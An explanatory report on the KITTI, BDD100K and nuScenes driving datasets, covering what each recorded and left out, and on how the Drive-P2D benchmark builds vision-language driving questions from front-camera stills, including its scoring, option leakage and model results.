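# KITTI, nuScenes and BDD100K as sources for AI evaluation, and what front-camera images cannot test

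## Driving datasets, benchmarks and the evidence a question needs

KITTI, nuScenes and BDD100K are public driving datasets, which are collections of sensor recordings with labels. Researchers use them to train and test the software cars use to detect other road users and, more recently, to test whether AI models can answer questions about traffic. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs, questions and scoring rules, and its builders often draw on someone else's dataset. People use the two words loosely, and the name KITTI covers both, but the difference matters because a benchmark can leave out most of what its dataset contains.

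*A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) covers 265 datasets. KITTI is the oldest of the three datasets in this report. A group from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago recorded it in and around Karlsruhe in 2011. The company nuTonomy recorded nuScenes in Boston and Singapore and released it in full in 2019. BDD100K comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and consists of videos that drivers in the United States uploaded from their own cars.

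### How recorded driving becomes a dataset

The car that carries the sensors is called the ego vehicle, and nearly every one has cameras. A camera records colour, lighting and edges, which are needed to tell a red light from a green one or a cyclist from a pedestrian. Its field of view is the angle it covers from the left edge of the image to the right, and anything outside that angle does not appear in the image. Each pixel gives the direction of an object but not its distance, so software has to estimate distance from cues such as apparent size.

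Lidar and radar measure distance directly. Lidar is a laser scanner, usually a spinning one, that times reflections and returns a point cloud, which is a set of 3D points at accurately known positions. Radar uses radio waves and locates objects less precisely, but it also measures speed, because the frequency of the echo shifts when an object moves towards or away from the sensor (the Doppler effect). It detects only motion along the line of sight this way, so a car crossing at a right angle produces hardly any shift. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) give typical ranges of 50 to 150 metres for lidar and 200 to 300 metres for radar. They argue that no single type of sensor is enough, since each fails under different conditions.

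Recordings from several sensors are useful together only if they describe the same moment. At 50 km/h a car covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, which is enough to put a lidar measurement and a photograph of the same cyclist visibly out of step. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, in *Vision meets Robotics*, describe how they fitted a contact to KITTI's rotating scanner so that it triggered the cameras each time it faced forward. On the nuScenes cars each camera fires as the lidar sweeps across the middle of that camera's field of view. The teams also calibrate the sensors, which means measuring exactly where each one sits relative to the others. After that, a point x in the lidar's coordinates maps to a pixel y in a camera image:

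y = P · R · T · x

Here T converts the point from the lidar's coordinates to the camera's, R rotates it to align with the corrected image, and P projects it onto the image plane. The formula gives a position for anything in front of the camera, including a pedestrian standing behind a lorry. It doesn't determine whether any of the pedestrian is visible at that position, a problem that recurs whenever someone writes questions from 3D labels.

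The builders then discard much of what they record. Caesar and colleagues started with 15 hours of driving and picked out by hand 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, about five and a half hours in all. They favoured busy intersections, construction sites, rare vehicles such as ambulances, and people crossing where they should not, deliberately including more difficult moments than an ordinary drive would contain. Geiger and colleagues put about a quarter of their recordings online, mainly the part for which they had 3D labels.

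*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes manual annotation as accurate but slow and costly, and lists its usual products as object classes, boxes, object outlines and velocities. A 2D box is a rectangle that marks where a car appears in the image, but not how far away it is. A 3D box is a cuboid in real space, with a position, a heading, and a length, width and height in metres. A program can use the 3D boxes of two cars to compute the distance between them, or work out which is in front, without processing any image.

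Annotators rarely label every image. In nuScenes, they label keyframes sampled twice a second, while the cameras take twelve pictures a second, so five out of six images have no labels. For BDD100K's still-image tasks, annotators labelled only the frame at the tenth second of each 40-second video (Yu, Chen and colleagues, *BDD100K*, 2018). The unlabelled images are still in the datasets, but a benchmark builder who uses them has to work without ready-made answers.

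### How a dataset becomes a benchmark

The early benchmarks on these recordings tested detection. A program drew boxes around objects in the sensor data, and a scoring rule compared them with the annotators' boxes. Newer benchmarks test vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models are usually built. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a connecting network aligns these with the language model's representation of words, and the language model writes an answer based on the image vectors and the text.

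A VLM with that design can take more than one picture. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) presents the Qwen team's driving model, which accepts images from up to eight directions and from several moments. A short text tag before each image gives its direction and its place in time. Such a model answers from a single front-facing photograph only when someone supplies no other images.

People write the questions, or programs generate them from the labels. NuScenes-QA, a large program-generated benchmark, has 460,000 question-answer pairs on 34,000 "visual scenes", according to *MMDrive* (2025). (These must be keyframes, as nuScenes has only 1,000 scenes by its own definition.) The questions ask whether an object exists, how many there are, what an object is, what state it is in, and how two objects compare. Changing how models answer and are scored changes the test, even when the recordings stay the same.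 In the original version, a model chose from a fixed list of answers, whereas *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests on a subset in which models wrote their answers freely.

The Qwen team's training data gives some idea of what models usually receive. The team gathered 24 public sets of driving questions and kept 3.09 million samples after filtering. About 62% of these had images from several cameras at a single moment, 20% had a single view at a single moment, and about 18% contained several moments or video. Driving questions therefore usually show no passage of time, and most include more than a front-camera still.

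### Three bodies of evidence

Any question about a driving scene involves three bodies of evidence: everything the sensors recorded, whatever the person or program that produced the reference answer relied on, and the model's input. Ideally the input would contain everything the answer depends on, but the way people build benchmarks doesn't guarantee this.

Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, give the distinction between answer key and input a formal shape. For a scene S, the builder of a benchmark has access to a "privileged world state" W(S), compiled from annotations, calibrated geometry, the tracks of objects over time, and maps. The model gets only

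X = (q, O_c(S))

where q is the question and O_c(S) is the set of camera views and moments that the configuration c lets through. Each question has a list of things that the observations must establish before anyone can justify an answer, such as the identity of the car in question or its movement over the last second. Nguyen and colleagues count the evidence as sufficient only if the admitted images support every item on the list. If one is missing, the right response is abstention: the model should decline to answer, even though W(S) contains the answer.

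Suppose a model receives one front-camera image and the question "Is it safe to change lanes?", meaning into the lane on the left. A careful driver would check the lane markings, the traffic ahead in that lane, whether another vehicle is alongside, and whether one is coming up from behind and how fast. The image may be enough to judge the markings and the traffic ahead, but it doesn't show a vehicle alongside or behind, and no single photograph can show that vehicle's speed.

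The evidence about the road behind is lost at a different stage in each dataset. In BDD100K it was never recorded, because the videos come from a camera in an ordinary driver's car, with no lidar or radar and no view to the rear, so no later work on the benchmark can recover it. KITTI's lidar scans the full circle, so a car close behind may well be in the point cloud, but Geiger and colleagues provide boxes only for objects within the forward reference camera's field of view. A program that generated an answer key from those boxes would treat the road behind as empty and might mark "yes" as correct when a car is closing in. In nuScenes the cameras, lidar and radars cover all directions, and the annotators draw boxes all the way round, so "no" could be the correct answer in a key based on those boxes. But a model given only the front image would have no grounds for that answer, and would reach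 it only by guessing or by a habit of caution.

The remedies differ accordingly: new recordings for BDD100K, more labels for KITTI, and for nuScenes simply handing over files that already exist.

A missing view is harder to notice when people write the answer key from the same front image that the model will get. The key and the input then agree, and a model can score full marks. But both lack the rear view, so the score measures agreement with people about how the road ahead looks, not whether the lane change is safe. Comparing the key with the input would not reveal this, so an evaluator has to list what the question requires.

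It is also easy to accidentally write an answer key that relies on more than the images show. The nuScenes annotators label an object throughout a scene as long as at least one lidar or radar point falls on it, but an object with so few points may be hard or impossible to see in the image. Anyone who turns those labels into questions about images has to check visibility separately.

### Hidden, cut off or out of view

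A road user can be partly or wholly missing from an image for three reasons. Occlusion means that something between the object and the sensor hides part or all of it, as when a parked van hides a child. Truncation means that the edge of the image cuts the object off, as when only the front half of an overtaking car appears. An object is out of view when it lies wholly outside the camera's field of view.

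The datasets label occlusion and truncation separately. According to the TensorFlow dataset catalogue, KITTI's occlusion label has four values (fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded, unknown), while its truncation label ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how far the object extends beyond the image. These are human judgements. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun explain in *The KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite* that the values in the raw recordings are averages over workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Yu and colleagues report that roughly half of the labelled objects in BDD100K are occluded and about 7% truncated. Such counts on still images include only objects that are at least partly visible, so they omit a pedestrian completely hidden behind a bus or a car in the blind spot.

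The distinction matters because each case needs different evidence. A second camera aimed to the side shows the rest of the truncated car and the car that was out of view. It helps much less with the child behind the van, because all the cameras on one car are in nearly the same place and the van blocks the view from most of them. Earlier images may help if the child was visible before walking behind the van. Yu and colleagues note that objects in their videos often disappear completely, behind something or off the edge of the frame, and then return.

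Using those earlier images takes temporal reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from how a scene changes over time. *From Segments to Scenes* (2025) describes this as a prerequisite for acting safely in traffic. For example, telling whether a car at the kerb is parked or pulling out takes temporal reasoning, because the two can look identical in a single frame.

In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test VLMs with questions about images from all three datasets, using only front-facing stills. One question template offers "Change lanes" among six possible actions. They acknowledge that leaving out multiple cameras, lidar, radar and video "constrains temporal reasoning and occlusion handling", but they do not mention road users outside the frame, the omission most relevant to a lane change.

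## What KITTI, nuScenes and BDD100K recorded and left out

Drive-P2D takes its front-facing still images from KITTI, recorded by a research car in Karlsruhe; BDD100K, recorded by phones on American dashboards; and nuScenes, recorded by two small electric cars with sensors on every side. All three teams chose their sensors and labels mainly for perception, the task of locating things around a car. Anyone who later writes questions about the recordings is limited by those choices, some of which are easy to overlook.

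### KITTI (2012)

Geiger and colleagues fitted a Volkswagen Passat estate with two pairs of forward-facing video cameras, one grayscale and one colour. They used both kinds because colour cameras lose some resolution and are less sensitive to light. The cameras in each pair sit about 54 cm apart, so software can calculate an object's distance from how much it shifts between the left and right images. A benchmark builder who takes single KITTI photographs can't measure distance this way, although the matching photograph is in the dataset.

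The lenses have a field of view of about 90 degrees. The published images show somewhat less because the team cropped them after correcting the lens distortion and also cut off the bonnet and the sky. A 64-beam lidar scans the full circle around the car ten times a second, with a range of 120 metres. A combined GPS and inertial unit records the car's position and acceleration a hundred times a second. The car had no radar.

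The KITTI team recorded six hours of traffic on 26, 28, 29 and 30 September and 3 October 2011. They drove on motorways, country roads and inner-city streets around Karlsruhe, always in daylight. Geiger and colleagues wrote that they hoped to add night, tunnels, fog and rain later, and Caesar and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists KITTI as having no night or rain data. Failure rates measured on KITTI therefore don't cover those conditions.

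KITTI's annotators drew 3D boxes around eight classes of object, including trams and seated people, but concentrated on cars and pedestrians. They labelled only objects in the reference camera's view, and left some of those unlabelled. In July 2012 the team added "don't care" labels for regions that contain unlabelled objects, according to the changelog on the KITTI website. A program that counts the boxes to answer "How many cars are there?" would undercount in such an image unless it also checked for those regions.

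KITTI's own benchmarks cover stereo vision, optical flow (how each pixel moves between images), visual odometry (working out the car's path from its images), detection and tracking. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* lists 7,481 training and 7,518 test images, each with a matching point cloud. According to the changelog, the team released the images in May 2012 and added the right-hand colour images and the lidar scans only in November, so for its first six months KITTI detection was a test on stills from one front camera.

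In 2014 the KITTI team added the three frames before each detection image, for methods that use motion. At ten frames a second, that is 0.3 seconds of history, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about four metres. This may help show which way something is moving, but it's too short to show a pedestrian who went behind a van two seconds earlier. Geiger and colleagues also removed the test sequences from the public raw recordings, so a benchmark builder who starts from a test image can't look up the longer video there.

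KITTI's licence, Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 3.0, requires attribution, forbids commercial use and requires any adapted versions that people share to carry the same terms. The website also limits the data to academic use. The site is still running, and researchers still submit results. According to a notice there, the team had to restore its servers from a month-old backup on 7 September 2026 and wants people to resubmit anything they sent in the weeks between.

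### BDD100K (2018)

The Berkeley team got BDD100K's videos from tens of thousands of drivers through Nexar, a dashcam company, rather than fitting sensors to its own car as KITTI's team did. Yu and colleagues describe 100,000 clips from more than 50,000 rides, each 40 seconds long, at 30 frames a second and a resolution of 720p. That is about 1,100 hours and 120 million frames, compared with six hours for KITTI. Many of the clips come from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest from other populous parts of the United States.

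BDD100K's videos include highways, residential streets, snow and rain, and about as many were filmed at night as during the day. Its training images contain 86,047 pedestrians, compared with 6,336 in KITTI's.

The BDD100K team accepted fewer sensors in exchange for this variety. Besides video, the phones logged only GPS and inertial readings, which Yu and colleagues say show "rough driving trajectories". According to a reply on the BDD100K forum, the phones took one GPS reading a second. In their 2018 announcement, the team said they hoped to provide panoramic video, stereo video, lidar and radar in future.

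Yu and colleagues give the resolution and frame rate of the BDD100K videos, but not the lens or field of view. In 2020 a forum user asked how the team protected its sensors from bad weather. The reply, signed by Fisher Yu, was that the cameras were iPhone 5s on dashboards, protected by the windscreen (Modhugu, 2020, *Data collection in different challenging weather conditions*). Raindrops and wipers may therefore cover part of the picture. BDD100K had tens of thousands of drivers, so this brief reply may describe the typical camera rather than every one.

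A year later another user asked for the cameras' intrinsics, the numbers that relate a pixel to a direction in space, which he had noticed in an older version of the dataset. The forum index shows no reply. The drivers also set up their own phones, so the camera's height and aim presumably differ from car to car. Without the intrinsics, height and aim, nobody can say exactly how wide a strip of road a clip covers, or reliably convert a position in the image into a distance.

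The labelled still from each BDD100K clip is one of about 1,200 frames. Annotators drew 2D boxes around objects in ten classes, marked lane lines and the areas where the car could drive, and tagged the weather, type of scene and time of day.

BDD100K divides drivable areas into two categories. "Directly drivable" road is where the driver already is and has priority, while "alternatively drivable" road is a lane the driver could move into. The annotators had no view to the side or rear, so the second label can't mean that moving over was safe at that moment. Yu and colleagues write in their announcement that the car may drive there but "has to be cautious", because another vehicle may have priority. An answer key for "Can the car change lanes?" based only on this label would leave out that caution.

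For tracking, BDD100K's annotators labelled 2,000 videos at five frames a second, or about 200 frames per video, and gave each road user an ID that stays the same throughout the clip. These labels can be used to answer questions about movement. Nearly all the other videos have only one labelled frame. The ten official tasks also include segmentation (assigning every pixel to a class) and imitation learning, in which a program learns to drive by copying the recorded drivers.

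The BDD100K toolkit is still on GitHub. The full videos are available from at least one unofficial source, *BDD100K videos* on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. A user there has split the original archive into 19 parts of up to 100 GiB each and provided checksums, so people can confirm that they have reassembled the uploader's file correctly. The page had 6,171 downloads in a month. An uploader's page on Hugging Face quotes the dataset's licence, which permits free use for education, research and not-for-profit purposes. A benchmark builder who relies on the unofficial copy should still check the licence, since an uploader can't grant rights that belong to the University of California.

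### nuScenes (2019)

nuTonomy, now called Motional, fitted two Renault Zoes with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. The front and side cameras each cover 70 degrees and the rear camera covers 110. Caesar and colleagues list the lidar as a 32-beam model with a range of up to 70 metres, so it has half as many beams as KITTI's and a shorter reach, but it turns twice as fast. The radars reach up to 250 metres. The dataset also includes detailed maps and readings from the car itself, such as steering angle and wheel speed.

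*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) disclosed some details of the rig years after the dataset's release. Its authors worked at Motional, and one of them, Holger Caesar, led the original project. The cars also had lidars for the blind spots, but the company never released that data because of quality problems. The team cut the top 300 rows of pixels from every image, judging that part of the view generally irrelevant to driving. That is probably right for most questions, though a traffic light hanging above a car at the stop line could fall in the missing strip.

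The nuScenes team used software to blur faces and number plates for privacy, and set it to blur too much rather than too little. This may matter for questions about what a pedestrian will do, because drivers often look at a pedestrian's face to judge whether the person has noticed the car, and the blurring may have removed that cue.

Fong and colleagues report that the nuScenes radars aren't synchronized with the other sensors, don't measure height, and pick up false echoes from wet roads and windows. Annotators still needed radar to label vehicles beyond the lidar's range. They took a vehicle's sideways position and size from the camera and its distance from the radar. They often couldn't observe its length, so they estimated it from what they knew about that type of vehicle. The 3D boxes in nuScenes are therefore usually measured, but at long range they can be partly estimated.

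Boston accounts for 55% of the nuScenes keyframes. The rest come from three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps left: One North (21.5%), Queenstown (13.5%) and Holland Village (10%). Rain scenes make up 19.4% of the data and night scenes 11.6%. The team counted any scene with drops on the windscreen as rain, even if the rain had stopped. The cars averaged 16 km/h over the drives from which the team chose its scenes, and the dataset includes no motorways.

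The 1,000 scenes contain 40,000 keyframes, which average 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians each. Annotators assigned objects to 23 classes and added attributes, such as whether a person is sitting or standing. They also wrote a short description of each scene. Caesar and colleagues intended people to also use the unlabelled images and scans between keyframes. Their detection task lets a program use the last half second of sensor data, and their tracking task lets it use all the data since the start of the scene.

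Caesar and colleagues published nuScenes under the 4.0 version of KITTI's licence. Fong and colleagues say that both academics and start-ups may use it for free, but Motional (2026) now mentions only free academic use and paid commercial licences, so a company would do well to ask first. The files are on Amazon's cloud, where anyone can browse them without an account, and Motional lists the dataset there as finalized.

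In September 2026, Motional released nuReasoning, a set of 20,000 clips of rare situations from five cities, with notes explaining why the car acted as it did and why other actions would have been unsafe. Unlike nuScenes, it was designed to test reasoning.

### Failure rates on hand-picked scenes

Suppose a model answers 10% of the questions on nuScenes images wrongly. It would be a mistake to expect it to fail 10% of the time on the road. A failure rate on a test is an average over the conditions in it:

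F = Σ w_c · f_c

Here f_c is how often the model fails in condition c, and w_c is that condition's share of the test. On the road the shares are different. If a model fails on 20% of busy junctions and 2% of everything else, and junctions make up 60% of the test, its failure rate is 12.8%. For a driver who spends a tenth of the time at busy junctions, the same model would fail 3.8% of the time. (The numbers are invented, but Caesar and colleagues do report that most of their data comes from intersections.)

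An evaluator who knows how much a fleet drives at night can correct for a dataset's share of night driving by changing the weights. Correcting for hand-picking is much harder. The nuScenes team selected 15 hours from a larger body of driving, then picked its scenes from those. The Robot Report quotes nuTonomy as saying it also added scenes with bicycles and other rare classes to balance the numbers. So a junction in nuScenes isn't a typical junction, and f_c itself is wrong, probably too high. Nobody can recover the rate for ordinary driving without the ordinary scenes, which the team discarded.

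The scenes are harder than average, but the selection also removed some difficulties. The scenes include no fast roads, where a driver has less time to react, and the team discarded any scene in which it couldn't align the camera and lidar well enough. The result may therefore not be a cautious upper limit.

Failure rates differ greatly between conditions. Caesar and colleagues tested three detectors on the night scenes in nuScenes. Average precision, a standard detection score, fell by 55% and 58% for the two detectors that used cameras and by 36% for the one that used lidar. Night scenes contain few objects and are harder to label, so some of the drop may come from the labels. Even so, results on nuScenes, which is 11.6% night, will differ greatly from results on BDD100K, which is half night, or KITTI, which has no night scenes.

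Yu and colleagues found a smaller gap on BDD100K. A detector trained on 30,000 daytime images scored 30.6 in daytime and 23.6 at other times. One trained on 30,000 images drawn at random from all hours scored 29.5 and 26.0, so mixed data closed about half the gap. BDD100K also has a selection effect, though a weaker one. Its clips come from people who chose to record and upload their driving, mostly in populous areas, and they may not drive like everyone else.

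Motional later used a better method to select images for nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 labelled photographs from nearly 500 drives. It chose about three quarters of them because a detector was uncertain about them, and sampled the rest uniformly. The failure rate on the uniform sample would be much closer to the rate in ordinary driving on those routes, while the other images would still supply plenty of hard cases. Each labelled photograph comes with six earlier and six later ones at half-second intervals, so nuImages also provides some history.

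Sampling few places causes a separate problem, which is that the test is smaller than it looks. At 16 km/h a car moves just over two metres between one keyframe and the next. A model that misses a parked lorry in one keyframe will probably miss it in the next, so 40 keyframes from one scene give much less information than 40 from different streets. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent samples as

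n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of images, m is the number per scene, and ρ is the correlation between a model's errors on images from the same scene. With 40,000 keyframes, 40 per scene and a correlation of 0.5 (an assumed value), there are only about 1,950 effective samples. The scenes are not independent of each other either, since they come from some 83 drives in four areas. Error bars that treat every keyframe as a fresh sample are much too narrow. More keyframes from the same areas would narrow them honestly, but only as a statement about those areas.

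Fong and colleagues quote a study which found that over 80% of nuScenes validation and test samples lie within five metres of a training sample. They consider this overlap acceptable for detecting road users and for planning, because nuTonomy wanted robotaxis for a fixed area, where knowing the streets is an advantage. They advise against using the original split for mapping tasks. In one case, a network meant to work out lane layout had learned to rely on patterns on the buildings.

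The same could happen with questions about lanes or junctions if a VLM trained on nuScenes images. Such training can be hard to rule out, because the dataset has been public since 2019 and developers don't always disclose their training data.

Fong and colleagues compared 32 detection methods across three datasets. Validation and test scores typically differed by 1.6% on nuScenes and 3.6% on KITTI, and the correlation between them was 99.7% on nuScenes and 82.4% on KITTI. They attributed this partly to nuScenes having more scenes, which made it easier to divide the data evenly. This consistency is a strength for ranking models, but it doesn't show that the models would work elsewhere, because the validation and test scenes come from the same neighbourhoods.

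There is some direct evidence that location matters. Yu and colleagues took a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset from German cities, and ran it on their American videos. It did much worse, and confused even simple categories such as sky and traffic signs. Caesar and colleagues saw a drop of only 1% to 8% on the Singapore part of nuScenes, but their detectors had trained on scenes from both Singapore and the United States. A KITTI score is therefore weak evidence about driving in Boston, as is a nuScenes score about driving in a city that its cars never visited.

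### How researchers use nuScenes now

Motional runs official nuScenes challenges in detection, tracking and two kinds of lidar segmentation. According to Fong and colleagues, detection scores rose steeply after 2019 and have recently levelled off. Much of the newer work uses the recordings for tasks the original team didn't set, such as building maps from the images, predicting which parts of the space around the car are occupied, and writing questions and instructions in ordinary language. Talk2Car was the first language dataset on nuScenes, with commands a passenger might give about an object in view. NuScenes-QA and several other question sets followed, including one on spatial understanding.

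nuScenes has also become a default test for planning, although Motional doesn't officially support this. In the usual version, a program proposes a path for the next three seconds and scores well if the path stays close to what the human driver did and avoids collisions. Fong and colleagues report an awkward result: a planner that received only the car's own past and present motion, with no camera, lidar or map data, matched or beat the best systems. Over three seconds, carrying on as before is often a good guess. They regard this as a basic flaw of open-loop tests, in which the proposed path has no effect on what happens next, and recommend simulations in which it does. Motional's later dataset nuPlan includes such a simulator.

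Researchers leave much of the nuScenes sensor data unused. The most common inputs on the detection leaderboard are lidar, cameras, or both. No submission has used the maps, even though Caesar and colleagues encouraged people to use them for every task. Nobody entered a method that combined cameras with radar in the first year, but such methods have since attracted more interest and closed much of the performance gap with lidar-only methods. One reason to stay with lidar is that the way objects are labelled gives it an advantage. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that a camera-only method can lose points for missing an object that no camera could have detected.

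KITTI's leaderboards list each class and difficulty level separately, but Fong and colleagues complain that most papers compare results only for cars at medium difficulty. A good headline result on KITTI may therefore not measure performance on pedestrians and cyclists, which are also in the data.

### Missing data and unused data

The table separates data that the cars never collected from data that benchmark builders could use but often don't. A smaller group falls between the two, made up of data that the teams recorded but didn't label or didn't publish.

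| | KITTI | BDD100K | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Two colour and two grayscale, all forward; lenses about 90° | One phone camera, forward; field of view undocumented | Six, covering all directions |
| Range sensors | 64-beam lidar | None | 32-beam lidar, five radars |
| Places | Karlsruhe and surroundings | New York, San Francisco Bay Area and other US regions | Boston and Singapore |
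| Conditions | Daylight on five days in autumn 2011 | About half night; includes rain and snow | 19.4% rain, 11.6% night |
| Length | 6 hours, about a quarter of it public | About 1,100 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Labelled frames | 7,481 training and 7,518 test images for detection | 100,000 stills; about 400,000 tracking frames | 40,000 keyframes |
| Licence | Non-commercial, academic | Education, research, not-for-profit | Non-commercial; paid licences for companies |
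| **Not recorded** | Side and rear images, radar, night, rain | Side and rear images, lidar, radar | Motorways, height in the radar data |
| **Recorded, but unlabelled or unpublished** | Road users behind the car (lidar only, no boxes); most of the raw recordings | Object labels for most frames of most videos | Blind-spot lidar, top strip of each image, unblurred faces |
| **Recorded, but often unused** | Second camera of each pair, lidar, preceding frames | Video before and after the labelled still, GPS and inertial data | Five of the six cameras, radar, maps, frames between keyframes, steering and speed data |

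## How recordings become test questions: the Drive-P2D benchmark

Drive-P2D, short for "perception to decision", gives a model one front-camera photograph, a question and a list of options. In *AutoDriDM*, an earlier version of the same work, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that they built the benchmark because they think existing driving benchmarks concentrate on whether a model recognises what is on the road and do too little to test whether it makes good decisions. Some evidence is lost at almost every step between the recordings and the final score.

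### Choosing the photographs

Tang and colleagues wrote 6,650 questions about 1,295 images. About 1,910 of the questions are about 465 images from nuScenes, about 3,220 are about 450 images from BDD100K, and 1,520 are about 380 images from KITTI. They combined the three datasets to cover more regions and kinds of road, and to reduce the influence of any one dataset's peculiarities.

Keeping only front images was the largest cut, because it discarded any other views, range measurements and video in each dataset. A practical reason for the choice is that the front view is the only one all three datasets share.

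Tang and colleagues have released the questions and answers without the images, but file names such as "scene4_token0" and "scene4_token9" suggest that they took several moments from the same nuScenes scene. The first of these has a risk score of 5, the highest, and the second has a 2. Scene 6 appears three times, with scores of 4, 5 and 3. So the benchmark seems to contain pictures from before and after a danger developed or passed, but a model gets each one alone. An evaluator who wanted to add the missing frames or cameras would have to find the original keyframes. This may take some work, because Tang and colleagues describe the image name only as an identifier that users should match to a file on their own computer.

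The next step was to remove near-duplicates. Tang and colleagues ran the images through ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and averaged its features over the whole picture, which gives one vector per image. They then compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two image vectors point in the same direction. Drive-P2D treated images with a similarity above 0.9 as near-duplicates and filtered them out. This makes the remaining images more independent of each other, which matters because a camera on a slow-moving car records many similar images.

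But near-duplicates are also the images that show motion. Two images taken half a second apart may be almost identical except that a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb. Averaging over the whole image reduces the weight of that small difference further. At the usual input size, ResNet-50's last feature map is a 7 by 7 grid, and a distant pedestrian may fill only one of its 49 cells. The filter measures visual similarity, so it can treat two images as near-duplicates even when a driver should act differently in each.

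### Six tasks

Tang and colleagues wrote two tasks for each of three levels, which they call Object, Scene and Decision. The table gives the number of options in their templates and the percentage scores of the two commercial models they tested.

| Task | What the model chooses | Sources | Options | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-1 | The object in the image that matters most for driving | All three | 5 | 67.48 | 62.90 |
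| Object-2 | The state of a named object, such as a traffic light | All three | 4 | 73.74 | 74.35 |
| Scene-1 | Weather and light | BDD100K | Any of 5 | 92.54 | 76.73 |
| Scene-2 | Special factors, such as roadworks or an accident | BDD100K | Any of 7 | 46.44 | 25.61 |
| Decision-1 | The best action | All three | 6 | 56.95 | 49.47 |
| Decision-2 | The risk of a named action, such as speeding up | All three | 3 | 51.91 | 55.11 |
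| Average | | | | 64.84 | 57.36 |

Both scene tasks use only BDD100K, so the scores don't show whether a model struggles with the task or with the source. A model with a low score on Scene-2 may be bad at recognising roadworks, or it may be bad at reading night-time pictures that a phone took through a windscreen. The average is a plain mean of the six task scores, so a third of it depends on BDD100K alone. If the other four tasks use the sources in proportion to their images, BDD100K determines over half of the average. Reporting the object and decision scores for the BDD100K images separately would remove the problem without new labels.

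The option lists can also give answers away. In the first hundred questions of the released file for Object-1, the usual options are building, vehicle, traffic light and pedestrian, sometimes with traffic sign. Ten questions have a rarer fifth option, such as a tree, a palisade or a traffic police officer, and in nine of those ten it is the correct answer. Presumably the annotators added an option when the usual list didn't contain the answer they wanted. A model could learn to pick the odd one out without processing the image at all. "Vehicle" is correct in 43 of the hundred, so a program that always chose it would do fairly well too. (These are the first rows of the file and not a random sample.)

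### Labels, risk ratings and scoring

Two experienced drivers from the team answered each question independently, and a third person settled any disagreement. Some comparable benchmarks had less checking. In *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a test on 500 single images of roads in Bangladesh, one student labeled each image and two others reviewed the labels.

Arbitration can hide which questions are doubtful, however. When two drivers disagree about whether to slow down, one of them may have made a mistake, or the photograph may not show enough to settle the question. The arbitrator has to pick a letter in either case. The released files contain the final letter but not the two original answers, which would have shown where the drivers disagreed.

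Two annotators also rated the risk in each image from 1 (minimal) to 5 (severe). Tang and colleagues define risk as how likely a collision is in the near future and how severe it would be, assuming a reasonable human driver. The annotators judged this from cues in the single image, such as right of way and the positions of pedestrians. Images with an average rating of at least 4 form the high-risk set, which has about 1,600 questions. The first hundred released ratings are all whole numbers, although averages of two ratings would often end in .5. The files may therefore contain rounded values, which would hide some of the disagreement between annotators here too.

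Scoring is simple for the four tasks with one correct letter. For the scene tasks, a model gets full credit for choosing exactly the right set of options, partial credit for choosing only some of them, and none if it includes a wrong one. A model that reports heavy traffic but misses the roadworks gets partial credit, while one that reports both but wrongly adds a school gets none. This rule stops models from earning credit by selecting every option, but for a driver, missing the roadworks is arguably a worse mistake than reporting a school that isn't there.

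The rule probably explains some very low scores. Gemma 4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, scored 0.89% on Scene-2. Tang and colleagues also found that the 38B version of InternVL did much worse than its size would suggest. In its reasoning on Scene-2, they found the assumption that it must choose one option from each category, such as lighting and weather, even where none applied.

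### What the models scored

GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 64.84%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57.36% and the largest open Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, at 57.33%. Gemma 4B came last with 34.10%. Newer models have since superseded GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both date from 2025, but nobody appears to have published Drive-P2D scores for the successors.

Other driving tests give some idea of how models have changed. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) reports benchmark scores of 80.1% for GPT-5.5 and 74.3% for the older GPT-4o. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four models drive a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park at low speed, using camera frames and direct commands to the car. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and none of the other models got halfway. The Drive-P2D scores are therefore a poor guide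 to what current models can do, but they still help show what the test measures.

One thing to check is how well a model could do by guessing. Decision-2 has three options, so random answers would score about 33%. Gemma 4B, Gemma 27B, LLaVA 7B and Phi 6B all scored between 29% and 32%. GPT-4.1's scores on the two decision tasks look similar, at 56.95% and 51.91%, but Decision-1 has six options. A common correction for guessing is

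s' = (s − c) / (1 − c)

where s is the score and c is the score expected from random answers. It gives 48% for Decision-1 and 28% for Decision-2, if every question has as many options as its template. GPT-4.1 was thus much better at choosing an action than at judging the risk of one.

The models did better in dangerous scenes. GPT-4.1's average score rose to 71.82% on the high-risk set, and its score for choosing an action rose from 56.95% to 71.75%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the important objects are easier to identify in such scenes and that the decisions follow common safety strategies.

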